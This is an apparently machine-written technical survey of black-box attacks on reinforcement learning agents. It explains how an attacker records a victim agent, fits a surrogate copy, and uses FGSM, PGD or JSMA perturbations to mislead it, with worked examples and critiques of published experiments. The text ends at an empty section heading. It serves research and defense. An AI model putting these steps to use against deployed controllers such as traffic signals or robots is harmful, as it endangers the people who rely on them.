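# Black-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents through surrogate policies copied from observed behavior

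## How an agent is attacked through a copy of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a road junction or the space around a robot. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen or a list of sensor readings, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The sum of the rewards in one episode, such as a game of Pong, is the return, and training adjusts the agent to increase it. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns an observation into an action or into a probability for each action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

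The neural networks that control reinforcement learning agents share a weakness with image classifiers. A carefully chosen change to the input, too small for a person to notice, can completely change the output. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute such a change directly. Operators of deployed agents have little reason to publish the weights, but they often cannot hide what the agent does. For example, if an agent controls a traffic light, everyone at the junction can see the light's phase. An attacker can therefore record the behavior of the trained agent (the victim), fit a model (the surrogate, or copy) to the recordings, and use the copy to find small input changes that are likely to mislead the victim.

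### What the attacker changes and what the attacker knows

The attack alters only what the victim observes, not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. A function $\nu$ replaces the true state $s$ with another state $\nu(s)$. The agent draws its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$, where $\pi$ is its policy, but the environment transitions from $s$. The paper gives the example of a car that steers by GPS. An error in the reported position does not move the car, but it may cause the car to hit a wall. The problem would be trivial if the attacker could report any state, so the definition restricts $\nu(s)$ to a set of allowed neighbors of $s$. This set is usually a box, meaning that no coordinate of the observation may change by more than $\varepsilon$,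 the perturbation budget. For a perturbation $\delta$, this is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 0.01 lets the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to one percent of the range.

Changing an agent's action does not always reduce its return. In Pong, for example, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is travelling toward the opponent. Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in expected return is at most a constant times the largest shift in action probabilities that any allowed perturbation can cause. With a discount factor of 0.99 (each reward counts one percent less than the one before it), the constant is almost 20,000 times the largest single reward, so the theorem guarantees safety only for policies that barely react to perturbations. For other policies, one has to run the attack and measure the return.

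In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights and therefore its gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input coordinate changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. Research papers often use "black-box" more loosely, for anything short of full access.

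### The four steps

1. Record. The attacker watches the victim at work, without interfering, and stores what it observes together with what it does.
2. Fit. The attacker trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation.
3. Compute. During the attack, the attacker takes the current observation and uses the gradient of the copy to find a perturbation, within the budget, that pushes the copy toward a different action.
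4. Deliver. The attacker adds the perturbation to the observation on its way to the victim. The victim acts on the altered observation, and the environment responds to that action.

The attacker does the recording and fitting once, in advance, and repeats the computing and delivering at every time step. The algorithm in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) follows this order exactly, and the copy is the only network it differentiates.

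The attack works only if a perturbation computed on the copy also changes the victim's action, which is called transfer. Transfer is not guaranteed, but the usual explanation for it is that two models of the same behavior have similar boundaries between their actions. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) argued in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* that similar boundaries are not necessary, and that it is enough for the two models to rely on the same input features, so that their gradients have a similar shape.

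### From substitute classifiers to copied agents

The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind hosted online and that returned only a label for each picture. They sent it pictures and trained their own network, the substitute, on the labels it returned. They started with 150 images and added more in rounds, shifting each image slightly in the directions to which the substitute was most sensitive and having MetaMind's classifier label the result. The final substitute recognized 81.20% of test digits, compared with 94.97% for MetaMind's classifier, but MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% of the images perturbed using the substitute's gradient. A second substitute, which started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, recognized only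 67.00% of test digits, but its perturbations still fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72% of the time. A follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), reported error rates of 96.19% on a classifier from Amazon and 88.94% on one from Google after only 800 queries.

Papernot and colleagues chose the inputs they submitted, and their substitute learned nothing useful when those inputs were images of random noise. An attacker who only records an agent cannot choose the inputs. The recorded observations are realistic because the victim actually encountered them, but they cover only the situations its own policy leads to. However, the attacker does not need a way to submit inputs. The copy also never has to play the game itself, so it largely avoids the compounding errors of an imitator acting alone.

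Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, brought the replica idea to reinforcement learning, with a victim that was still in training. In the same year Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked finished agents on four Atari games, and they did it without copying anybody. Their surrogates were agents trained from scratch in the same simulator as the victim. In one variant the surrogate came from the same training algorithm with a different random start, and in the other from a different algorithm. The perturbations transferred in both, less well the less the attacker knew, though for most games even a surrogate from another algorithm cut the victim's return significantly. (In the variant with the same algorithm the attacker also knows the victim's architecture, which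 NIST would class as gray-box.)

Training a surrogate from scratch takes time and requires access to the simulator and a reward to train on. For two of their three algorithms, Huang and colleagues ran each agent through 200 million simulator steps, which took a day and a half to two days. Unlike a copy, which models one particular victim, a surrogate trained from scratch models only the task. Two strong Pong players can move differently on the same frame, and such a surrogate contains no information about which move the victim would make.

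Inkawhich and colleagues compared attacks based on a copy of the victim with attacks based on a surrogate trained in the victim's own environment. They used four Atari games and victims from two training algorithms. The copy, which they called an "imitator", learned only from the victim's frames and actions. The surrogate was a model identical to the victim, and they intended it as an upper bound. The imitator did about as well as the surrogate in all four games, although they had deliberately given it a different architecture from the victim's. Training the imitator took a lot of data, however. They repeatedly refilled a buffer of 100,000 recorded steps until they reached 2.5 million training iterations, which is roughly five million recorded steps if an iteration is one batch of 64.

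### Fitting the copy

Learning a policy from the recorded behavior of another agent goes by the name of imitation learning. Its plainest form is behavior cloning, which treats the recordings as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, name the action. If the recordings hold $N$ pairs $(o_t, a_t)$ and the copy $\hat\pi_\phi$ has weights $\phi$, training minimizes the cross-entropy loss

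$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \hat\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_t).$$

Each term in the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy gives to the action the victim took. A probability of 0.9 gives a term of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. The formula does not include rewards. If actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the copy predicts the value directly and the loss is a regression error.

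The natural way to test a copy is to measure action agreement, the share of observations on which the copy and the victim choose the same action. The attacker preferably measures this on recordings not used to train the copy.

### Computing the perturbation

The attacker now has a network whose gradients are available. Let $J(o, a) = -\log \hat\pi(a \mid o)$ be the loss of the copy on observation $o$ for action $a$, and let $\hat a$ be the action the copy currently ranks highest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers, makes the current action as improbable as it can in a single step:

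$$o' = o + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o, \hat a)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_o J$ has one entry for each coordinate of the observation. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every coordinate by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Computing $J$ requires a label. Classifiers come with correct labels, but game frames aren't labeled with the correct move. Huang and colleagues therefore assumed that the policy plays well and used its preferred action as the label. The formula above uses the copy's preferred action in the same way.

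This version is untargeted: any other action will do. An attacker who wants one particular action $a^*$ lowers the loss for that action instead, which reverses the sign, as in the targeted formula that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gave for classifiers:

$$o' = o - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o, a^*)\big).$$

FGSM treats the network as if it were linear around $o$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the method that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard test of robustness, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh at each one:

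$$o^{0} = o, \qquad o^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(o^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o J(o^{k}, \hat a)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any coordinate that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the edge of the box. The targeted version again replaces $\hat a$ with $a^*$ and the plus sign with a minus sign. A single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ is FGSM.

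PGD is the stronger method against the model whose gradient it uses, but not necessarily against the victim. Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step perturbations transfer somewhat less well between image classifiers than single-step ones. Inkawhich and colleagues were surprised by how little an iterative method helped against Atari agents. They suspected that the extra steps tailor the perturbation to peculiarities of the copy that the victim does not share.

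### An example with two inputs

Suppose the victim observes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and pushes right when $2.0x + 0.5y > 0$ and left otherwise. The attacker's copy pushes right when $1.6x + 0.7y > 0$. The copy's first weight is 20% too low and its second is 40% too high, but the two rules still agree on about 95% of observations if these are spread evenly in all directions around the origin.

Suppose the observation is $(0.05, 0.04)$ and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The victim's score is $0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12$ and the copy's is $0.08 + 0.028 = 0.108$, so both policies push right. To get a gradient, the attacker converts the copy's score $z$ into a probability of pushing right with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which here gives 0.527. The gradient of $J$ for the action "right" is then $-(1 - 0.527)$ times the copy's weights, or about $(-0.76, -0.33)$. Both components are negative,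 so the FGSM step is $(-0.05, -0.05)$ and the altered observation is $(0.00, -0.01)$. The copy's score drops to $-0.007$. When the attacker delivers the same observation to the victim, the victim's score is $-0.005$, and it pushes left.

The errors in the copy's weights did not affect the attack because FGSM uses only the weights' signs. If the copy had given $y$ a negative weight, the step would have been $(-0.05, +0.05)$, the victim's score would have stayed positive at 0.045, and the attack would have failed.

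An attacker without a copy could add or subtract 0.05 on each input at random. Of the four combinations, only $(-0.05, -0.05)$ turns the victim to the left; the other three leave it with scores of 0.045, 0.195 and 0.245. Random signs therefore succeed one time in four, while the attack using the copy succeeds every time. The copy gives a clear advantage, but an attacker guessing at random would do nearly as well with a few attempts.

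### Why noise should be a weak attack on images

The gap between a gradient step and random noise widens as inputs are added. If a score sums $d$ inputs, each with the same weight $w > 0$, a gradient step moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and the score moves by $\varepsilon w d$. With random signs, most of the moves cancel, and the change in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\varepsilon w \sqrt d$. The gradient step therefore moves the score about $\sqrt d$ times as far. Atari agents commonly read frames of 84 × 84 pixels, so $d = 7{,}056$ and the ratio is 84 for a single frame. For the stack of four frames that these agents usually receive, it is 168.

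Goodfellow and colleagues had made the core of this argument in 2014, when they pointed out that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output of a linear model, while noise with zero mean has an expected effect of zero. Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, proved the general result for linear classifiers, and for nonlinear ones whose decision boundary is nearly flat close to the input. Up to constants, noise has to be larger than the best perturbation by a factor of

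$$\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

The factor is $\sqrt d$ when all weights are equal and about $0.8\sqrt d$ when they point in a random direction. It falls to 1 when only one input matters, because there are then no effects from different inputs to cancel each other. For the victim in the example, it is $2.5/2.06$, or about 1.2. For a controller with 16 input numbers, it is at most 4. A copy therefore helps an attacker much more against an agent that takes pixels as input than against one that uses a handful of sensors.

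By the same arithmetic, even poor copies seem useful. If a copy gets the sign of the weight right on only 60% of the pixels, the wrong 40% cancel two thirds of the right ones, but the score still moves by $0.2\,\varepsilon w d$. On one frame, that is about 17 times the typical effect of random signs.

In later experiments, random noise often did as well as the copy, although the argument above suggests that noise should be a poor attack on images. One weakness of that argument is that it assumes the network is nearly linear around frames it was never trained on. Atari frames contain no natural noise, and Inkawhich and colleagues found that small uniform noise significantly lowered the scores of agents trained on clean frames. They could not tell whether a perturbation worked because of its direction or because any perturbation would have, so they ran their transfer experiments only on victims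 that had trained with noise. A study that skips this precaution needs a baseline that doesn't use the copy, either random noise or a fixed rule at the same budget, to show that the damage came from using the copy.

### What the attacker may or may not have

Attacks labeled "black-box" can require very different access. The table compares what four of them need to build their surrogates.

| Attack | Victim's actions | Rewards | Simulator | Victim queries | Observation |
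|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, surrogate from scratch | no | yes | yes | no | full |
| Inkawhich and colleagues, imitator | yes | no | no | no | full |
| Saleh and colleagues, traffic signal | yes | no | no | no | partial |
| Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* | yes | yes | yes | no | full |

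Behavior cloning requires the agent's actions. If they are hidden, the attacker can instead train a model on the frames alone to predict the next frame, since the paddle's movement reveals what the agent did. When Inkawhich and colleagues tried this, perturbations computed on the frame predictor were generally weaker than those computed on the imitator, but about as strong in Breakout.

An attacker doesn't need rewards to clone the victim, but can use them to learn what the victim is trying to achieve and so which moments are worth attacking. With a simulator, the attacker can train their own agents, as Fan and colleagues do in addition to using recordings of safe behavior.

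A victim query is a run of the victim on an input the attacker chooses, made to observe the output. Fan and colleagues count every such run, whether it is used to train the surrogate or to search for a perturbation, but they do not count the victim's normal operation during the attack. White-box attacks imply unlimited queries. An attacker who cannot query the victim cannot test a perturbation on it before delivering it.

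In a video game, an attacker can see the victim's full observation because it is all on the screen. At a road junction, however, a roadside attacker may know the queue on one approach and nothing about the other three, so the copy has to predict the victim's action from only part of the information the victim uses.

In every row, the attacker can alter the observation before the victim acts on it. Inkawhich and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that sends its camera images over a wireless link to a server running the agent, and receives commands over a separate channel. An intruder on the wireless link could read and change the images. Whether the intruder could also record the agent's actions would depend on how well the operator had protected the second channel.

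## Steering a deep Q-network while it learns (2017)

Behzadan and Munir's attack targets a victim that is still learning to play. The attacker therefore cannot finish the copy in advance and instead updates it at every time step. Behzadan and Munir call this copy a replica. They named the attack "policy induction" because the attacker wants the victim to learn a particular bad policy, not just to make mistakes.

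### Q-learning and the deep Q-network

The victim is a deep Q-network (DQN). *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced this type of agent for Atari games. A DQN learns a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the discounted return the agent will receive if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. The network outputs one estimate for each action, and the agent derives its policy from these estimates by taking the action with the highest value.

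The training method, Q-learning, relies on a consistency condition: the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. After a transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$, the agent computes a target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s_{t+1}, a'; \theta^-)$$

and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce the squared error $(y_t - Q(s_t, a_t; \theta))^2$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat Q$ is the target network, a second network with older weights $\theta^-$. If the agent computed targets with the network it is training, every update would also move the targets. The 2015 version of DQN therefore copies the current weights into the target network only every $\tau$ steps and freezes them in between, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, explain.

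A DQN in training takes some actions at random to discover better ones. At first all its actions are random, and the share of random actions falls as training goes on. It stores its transitions in a memory and trains on random samples from it. Old transitions remain usable because the target depends on the best next action rather than the one the agent took next. For the same reason, an attacker's network can learn from the victim's transitions.

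### The attack step by step

Before the victim starts to learn, the attacker trains a separate DQN on a reward of the attacker's choice. In the Pong experiments this reward was the negative of the victim's, so the resulting adversarial policy $\pi_{adv}$ tries to lose as often as possible. The attacker also creates the replica, a DQN with random weights. At every time step, the attacker then does the following:

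1. Observe the victim's transition $(s_t, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$.
2. Look up the action that the adversarial policy would take next, $a_{adv} = \pi_{adv}(s_{t+1})$.
3. Compute a perturbation $\delta_{t+1}$ that makes $a_{adv}$ the highest-valued action in the replica's target network.
4. Train the replica on the transition, with the perturbed next state in place of the real one.
5. Show the perturbed state $s_{t+1} + \delta_{t+1}$ to the victim.

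With primes for the replica's networks and weights, the replica's target is

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q'(s_{t+1} + \delta_{t+1}, a'; \theta'^-),$$

and a gradient step on $(y_t - Q'(s_t, a_t; \theta'))^2$ updates its weights $\theta'$. (The algorithm as printed omits $\gamma$ and adds the perturbation twice, which are probably slips.) Every $c$ steps, the attacker copies $\theta'$ into the replica's own target network.

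The replica is trained by Q-learning on the observed rewards rather than by imitating the victim's actions. The victim's action $a_t$ only determines which of the replica's outputs to correct. If the victim makes a bad move and loses a point, the replica learns to avoid that move, while a behavior clone would learn to repeat it. In this respect the replica resembles the surrogates that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch, except that it learns from the victim's games instead of its own.

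The attacker needs the victim's reward function, which Behzadan and Munir assume the attacker knows. They suggest that an attacker who doesn't know it could infer it from the victim's behavior. They also assume that the attacker knows the format of the inputs and has an estimate of how often the victim updates its target network.

A perturbed observation can harm the victim by making it take a wrong action or by distorting the target it learns from. Suppose the victim has just moved its paddle up and nobody has scored. In the next state, its networks assign values of 0.50 to "up", 0.20 to "down" and 0.30 to "stand". With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the last move is 0.495. If a perturbation changes the three values to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20, the victim moves down when it should have moved up, unless it acts at random, but the target falls only to 0.446. The target includes the highest value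 but not the action it belongs to, so the update does not teach the victim that moving down is right.

If moving down then loses the point, the victim receives a reward of −1 and learns to value "down" less in frames that look like the perturbed one. The attacker cannot change the score, so the victim keeps correcting itself from the rewards. To succeed, the attacker has to find new perturbations faster than the victim learns to cope with the old ones.

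### How JSMA chooses pixels

Behzadan and Munir used two methods to force a particular action. FGSM makes a small change to every pixel. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues developed JSMA for image classifiers in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015).

JSMA computes the derivative of every output $F_j$ with respect to every pixel $x_i$. In a DQN, the outputs are the values of the actions. If the attacker wants the network to choose output $t$, each pixel gets the score

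$$S_i = \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A pixel scores zero if brightening it would lower the wanted output or raise the sum of the other outputs. JSMA brightens the pixels with the highest scores, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats until the network chooses $t$ or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. It uses a similar score to choose pixels to darken.

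Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the algorithm scores pixels in pairs. For example, suppose one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the wanted output and 0.1 for the sum of the others, and a second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each fails alone, but their derivatives add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions.

On handwritten digits of 784 pixels, JSMA made a classifier output the attacker's chosen digit in 97.10% of attempts, changing 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32. A limit on the number of changed pixels is very different from the budget $\varepsilon$. Behzadan and Munir state neither limit for their Pong experiments, so it is hard to say how visible their perturbations were.

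### The Pong experiments

The victim learned to play a version of Pong written in Python, against an opponent that followed simple rules. It saw four frames of 80 × 80 pixels at a time and could move up, move down or stand still. After about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours, it won only 51% of the time, and it took two weeks to pass 80%.

Behzadan and Munir first tested whether perturbations could push a DQN toward a chosen action. With full access to the victim, they saved its network at regular intervals during training and drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from its memory. In each pair, they perturbed the later state to make the network choose a random action other than its preferred one. JSMA succeeded every time, at every stage of training, while FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations. Without a tight limit, JSMA can keep changing pixels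 until the network's choice changes, which makes its perfect record less impressive.

They then trained another Q-network on the same memory and gave it the perturbed states. More than 70% of the perturbations, from both methods, affected this network too. This is close to the best case for transfer, since the two networks had similar architectures and learned from identical experience. The test also reversed the direction of the attack by transferring perturbations from the victim's network to the other one, though this probably matters little with two such similar networks. A larger limitation is that "affected" could mean any change of action, while steering requires a particular one. With three actions, a perturbation that changed the choice at random would produce the wanted action about half the time.

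In the final experiment, Behzadan and Munir ran the complete attack, using JSMA on the replica to compute a perturbation for every observation. The attacked agent's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked agent, and the attacked agent continued to lose. They plot this result but do not report final scores, the number of runs, or how often the replica and the victim preferred the same action.

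The plot shows that the attack hurts the victim, but not that the victim learned the adversarial policy. The perturbations continued throughout, so an agent with a good policy could have lost in the same way. To check whether the victim learned the adversarial policy, one would have to switch off the attack and let it play on clean frames, or count how often it chose that policy's action.

### Noise and recovery

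The experiments also lack a baseline that uses no replica. For JSMA, an obvious baseline would brighten the same number of randomly chosen pixels. A fixed rule that paints over the ball might work even better.

Later in 2017, Kos and Song (2017) compared FGSM with random noise in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, though on a Pong agent that had finished its initial training and with access to its weights. Their agent used a different algorithm, A3C, and frames of 42 × 42 pixels. Uniform noise between 0 and 0.02 had little effect, while noise up to 0.05 or more severely degraded play. FGSM worked at 0.001, so noise had to be 20 to 50 times larger. This is the order of magnitude expected from the linear argument for 1,764 pixels, whose square root is 42. The direction of a perturbation can therefore matter a great deal in Pong. But Kos and Song took the direction from the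 victim's own gradient, so we cannot tell from their result how much of the advantage remains when the gradient comes from a replica.

They also let the agent keep learning with an FGSM perturbation in every frame, and it returned to good performance. This suggests that a victim can adapt during training, as expected if it still receives the true rewards.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, studied whether DQNs playing Breakout and Pong recover from attacks on their observations. The attacker had the victim's weights and started when the victim's return was close to its best. It perturbed each observation with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004. Agents with 20% or 40% of their observations perturbed got worse at first and then recovered, but those at 80% and 100% did not recover before the experiment ended.

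This time they also tested the agents on clean frames. Agents trained under the 20% and 40% attacks played almost as well as the original, while those trained under the 80% and 100% attacks played badly. Perturbations during training can therefore damage what a DQN learns, not only how it acts during the attack. This result is the best support for the idea behind policy induction, but it is indirect because the perturbations were untargeted and computed from the victim's weights. The experiment tested neither the replica nor the adversarial policy.

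An attacker who wants to corrupt learning may not need a replica. In *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), the attacker permutes the states that the victim observes, so that the victim learns the rules of a false environment. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact rules of the real one. But the attack doesn't stay within a small perturbation budget, because it replaces one state with another.

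### Whether the attacker sees the victim's weights

In *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019) objected that Behzadan and Munir's evaluation let attackers periodically sample the victim's parameters and architecture, which would make the attack much less of a black-box one. But a table in the 2019 paper lists the victim's weights and network structure as inaccessible to Behzadan and Munir's attacker.

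The objection is correct about the preliminary tests but not about the attack itself. In the tests of vulnerability and transfer, Behzadan and Munir saved the victim's network at regular intervals and computed perturbations on it. The attack algorithm has no such step. It periodically copies weights from the replica's main network to the replica's target network, and it takes nothing from the victim except transitions. However, the 70% transfer rate, the only direct measurement of transfer, comes from an experiment that used the victim's weights and memory.

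Zhao and colleagues also raised a stronger objection, that the attacker has full access to the training environment and settings. The attacker needs an environment in which to train the adversarial policy and has to know that the victim is a DQN. Behzadan and Munir argue that an attacker can guess the architecture from the type of input, for example a convolutional network for images, but they did not test how well the attack works after a wrong guess.

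### Noise in the weights as a defense

Behzadan and Munir expected the attack to become more effective as the victim's random actions became rarer, and so they looked for a defense in the way an agent explores. Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, replaced random actions with random changes to the network's weights. They used NoisyNet, an existing design in which a weight has the form

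$$w = \mu + \sigma \xi.$$

The agent learns $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and repeatedly draws noise $\xi$ during training. Behzadan and Munir hypothesized that this randomness would make the victim harder to replicate, so that fewer perturbations would transfer, and that the wider exploration would also make the policy more robust.

They trained four models, two ordinary DQNs and two with NoisyNet, for each of three Atari games: Enduro, Assault and one the paper calls "Blackout", presumably Breakout. All attacks used FGSM and could change each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness level. After 200 million training iterations, both white-box and black-box attacks reduced the performance of the NoisyNet agents less than that of the ordinary DQNs. White-box attacks don't rely on transfer, so reduced transfer cannot fully explain this difference.

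When attacked during training, the ordinary DQNs deteriorated in all three games. The NoisyNet agents deteriorated less, and hardly at all in Assault. The results appear only as plots, with at most two agents of each kind per game. The attack also began only once the victim's values were approaching their optimum, whereas the 2017 attack starts with the first observation. The experiment therefore shows that NoisyNet helps an agent keep a good policy under attack, but not that it helps an agent learn one.

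In the recovery experiments of December 2017, by contrast, the ordinary DQNs scored higher than the NoisyNet agents in every comparison, on both Breakout and Pong, under an FGSM perturbation of practically the same size in every frame. The two findings may be compatible, since the earlier one compares scores under attack and the later one compares how much the attack reduced them. Many of the earlier agents had also trained under attack. The 2018 paper cites the earlier work but does not discuss the difference.

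## Copying a trained agent from a few thousand recorded steps (2019)

Policy induction targets a victim that is still learning. Two years later, Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, attacked agents that had finished training, using copies built from at most 5,000 recorded steps. In one attack, a second agent uses the copy to decide when to disturb the victim. In the other, the attacker computes FGSM perturbations on the copy and presents them to the victim.

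Besides the recordings, the attacker has a replica of the victim's environment, such as the simulator, and sees the victim's reward at every step. It can alter what the victim observes, but not the reward.

### The victims

The victims play CartPole, a small standard task in which a cart must balance a pole hinged on top of it. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of the pole's tip. At each step it pushes the cart left or right and receives a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays too far from the center, or 500 steps have passed, so the maximum return is 500.

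One victim is a DQN. The other two were trained with A2C and PPO2, which directly learn a policy and an estimate of how good each state is, rather than a separate value for each action. *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, a companion paper by the same two researchers (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), reports training the DQN for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO2 for a million.

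### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

A behavior clone predicts which action the victim will take, but not how much worse the other actions would be. An attacker who wants to force the most harmful action needs to know both. Behzadan and Hsu therefore used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues introduced in a 2017 paper of the same name to give a learning agent a head start from recordings of someone else's play. Like a DQN, the network outputs a value for every action. It first trains on the recordings alone, minimizing a weighted sum of four terms, $J_{DQ}$, $J_n$, $J_E$ and $J_{L2}$.

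$J_{DQ}$ is the squared one-step Q-learning error, except that the current network picks the best next action and the target network supplies its value, which reduces the tendency of Q-learning to overestimate. $J_n$ is the same error over ten steps. Its target sums ten recorded rewards before adding an estimated value, so a late reward affects the values of earlier states sooner. $J_{L2}$ penalizes large weights to keep the network from memorizing a small set of recordings.

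The imitation happens in $J_E$, the large-margin loss. If the recorded agent took action $a_E$ in state $s$, then

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E),$$

where the margin $l(a_E, a)$ is 0 for the recorded action and 0.8 for any other. Suppose the victim pushed right, and the copy values "right" at 98.0 and "left" at 97.5. The loss is $(97.5 + 0.8) - 98.0 = 0.3$. It disappears once "right" leads by at least 0.8.

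Neither kind of loss would be enough alone. The recordings contain only the actions that the victim took, so they don't constrain the values of the other actions. Q-learning always uses the highest value in the next state, so it would spread these arbitrary values through the whole network. The margin loss prevents this by keeping the values of untried actions below the value of the recorded one. With the margin loss alone, the copy would rank the actions correctly, but nothing would connect the values of one state to those of the next. Combining the losses gives the attacker a full set of action values even for A2C and PPO2, which have none of their own. However, the values of untried actions partly reflect the margin, a number the programmer chose.

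After this first phase, the DQfD agent starts to play for itself and trains on both its own experience and the recordings. It keeps the recordings permanently and applies the margin loss only to them. This second phase can make the agent better than the demonstrator. Hester and colleagues report that DQfD outperformed the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games. Such improvement is desirable in a learning agent, but an attacker wants a copy that also makes the victim's mistakes.

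### Choosing when to disturb the victim

In the first attack, the attacker trains a second agent, also a DQN, whose only decision at each step is whether to disturb the victim. If it does, the victim takes the action the copy assigns the lowest value. Each disturbance lowers the second agent's reward by 1, and at the end of the episode it receives 500 minus the victim's return. A disturbance therefore raises the second agent's total reward only if it shortens the episode by more than one step.

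Behzadan and Hsu assume that every disturbance succeeds, so the victim always takes the chosen action. They do not compute a change to the observation or check whether the victim responds to one. The experiment therefore tests the timing of an attack but not transfer.

The table gives the average regret (the return the victim loses), with the number of perturbations per episode in parentheses. The last column comes from the companion paper, where the attacker had the victim's own value estimates.

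| Victim | 5,000 recorded steps | 2,500 | 1,000 | Victim's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 490.73 (7.12) | 488.12 (8.09) | 486.37 (10.55) | 491.15 (6.95) |
| A2C | 490.88 (8.48) | 487.64 (8.73) | 487.21 (6.23) | 488.16 (8.71) |
| PPO2 | 490.23 (8.73) | 487.23 (7.76) | 477.61 (7.31) | 490.47 (7.72) |

The copied values work about as well as the real ones, and slightly better for A2C. Behzadan and Hsu conclude that fewer recordings make the attack less efficient. This is true of the regret, but the number of perturbations rises only for the DQN and falls for PPO2.

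These results look impressive, but the copy deserves little of the credit, because CartPole has only two actions.

 

The lowest-valued action is always the one the victim would not have taken, so the copy only predicts the victim's next push. A behavior clone could also do this, and an attacker who can see the push in advance needs no copy.

The timing also contributes little. A regret of about 491 means the pole fell after about nine steps, and the shortest episode in the companion paper lasted eight. With copies from 5,000 recorded steps, the second agent disturbed between 77% and 93% of the steps. A fixed rule that forces the wrong push from the first step would presumably end the episode just as fast, with one or two more perturbations. Timing should matter more when perturbations are limited. When Behzadan and Hsu allowed only five per episode and used the victim's own values, the regret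 during training was 462.5 for the DQN, but only 224 for A2C and 268.2 for PPO2. They did not repeat this harder test with copies.

The attack also requires access to more than the recorded steps. In the printed algorithm, the second agent trains against the victim's own policy, which chooses the action at every undisturbed step. An attacker could train the second agent against the copy instead, but the paper does not describe this.

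### Testing whether perturbations transfer

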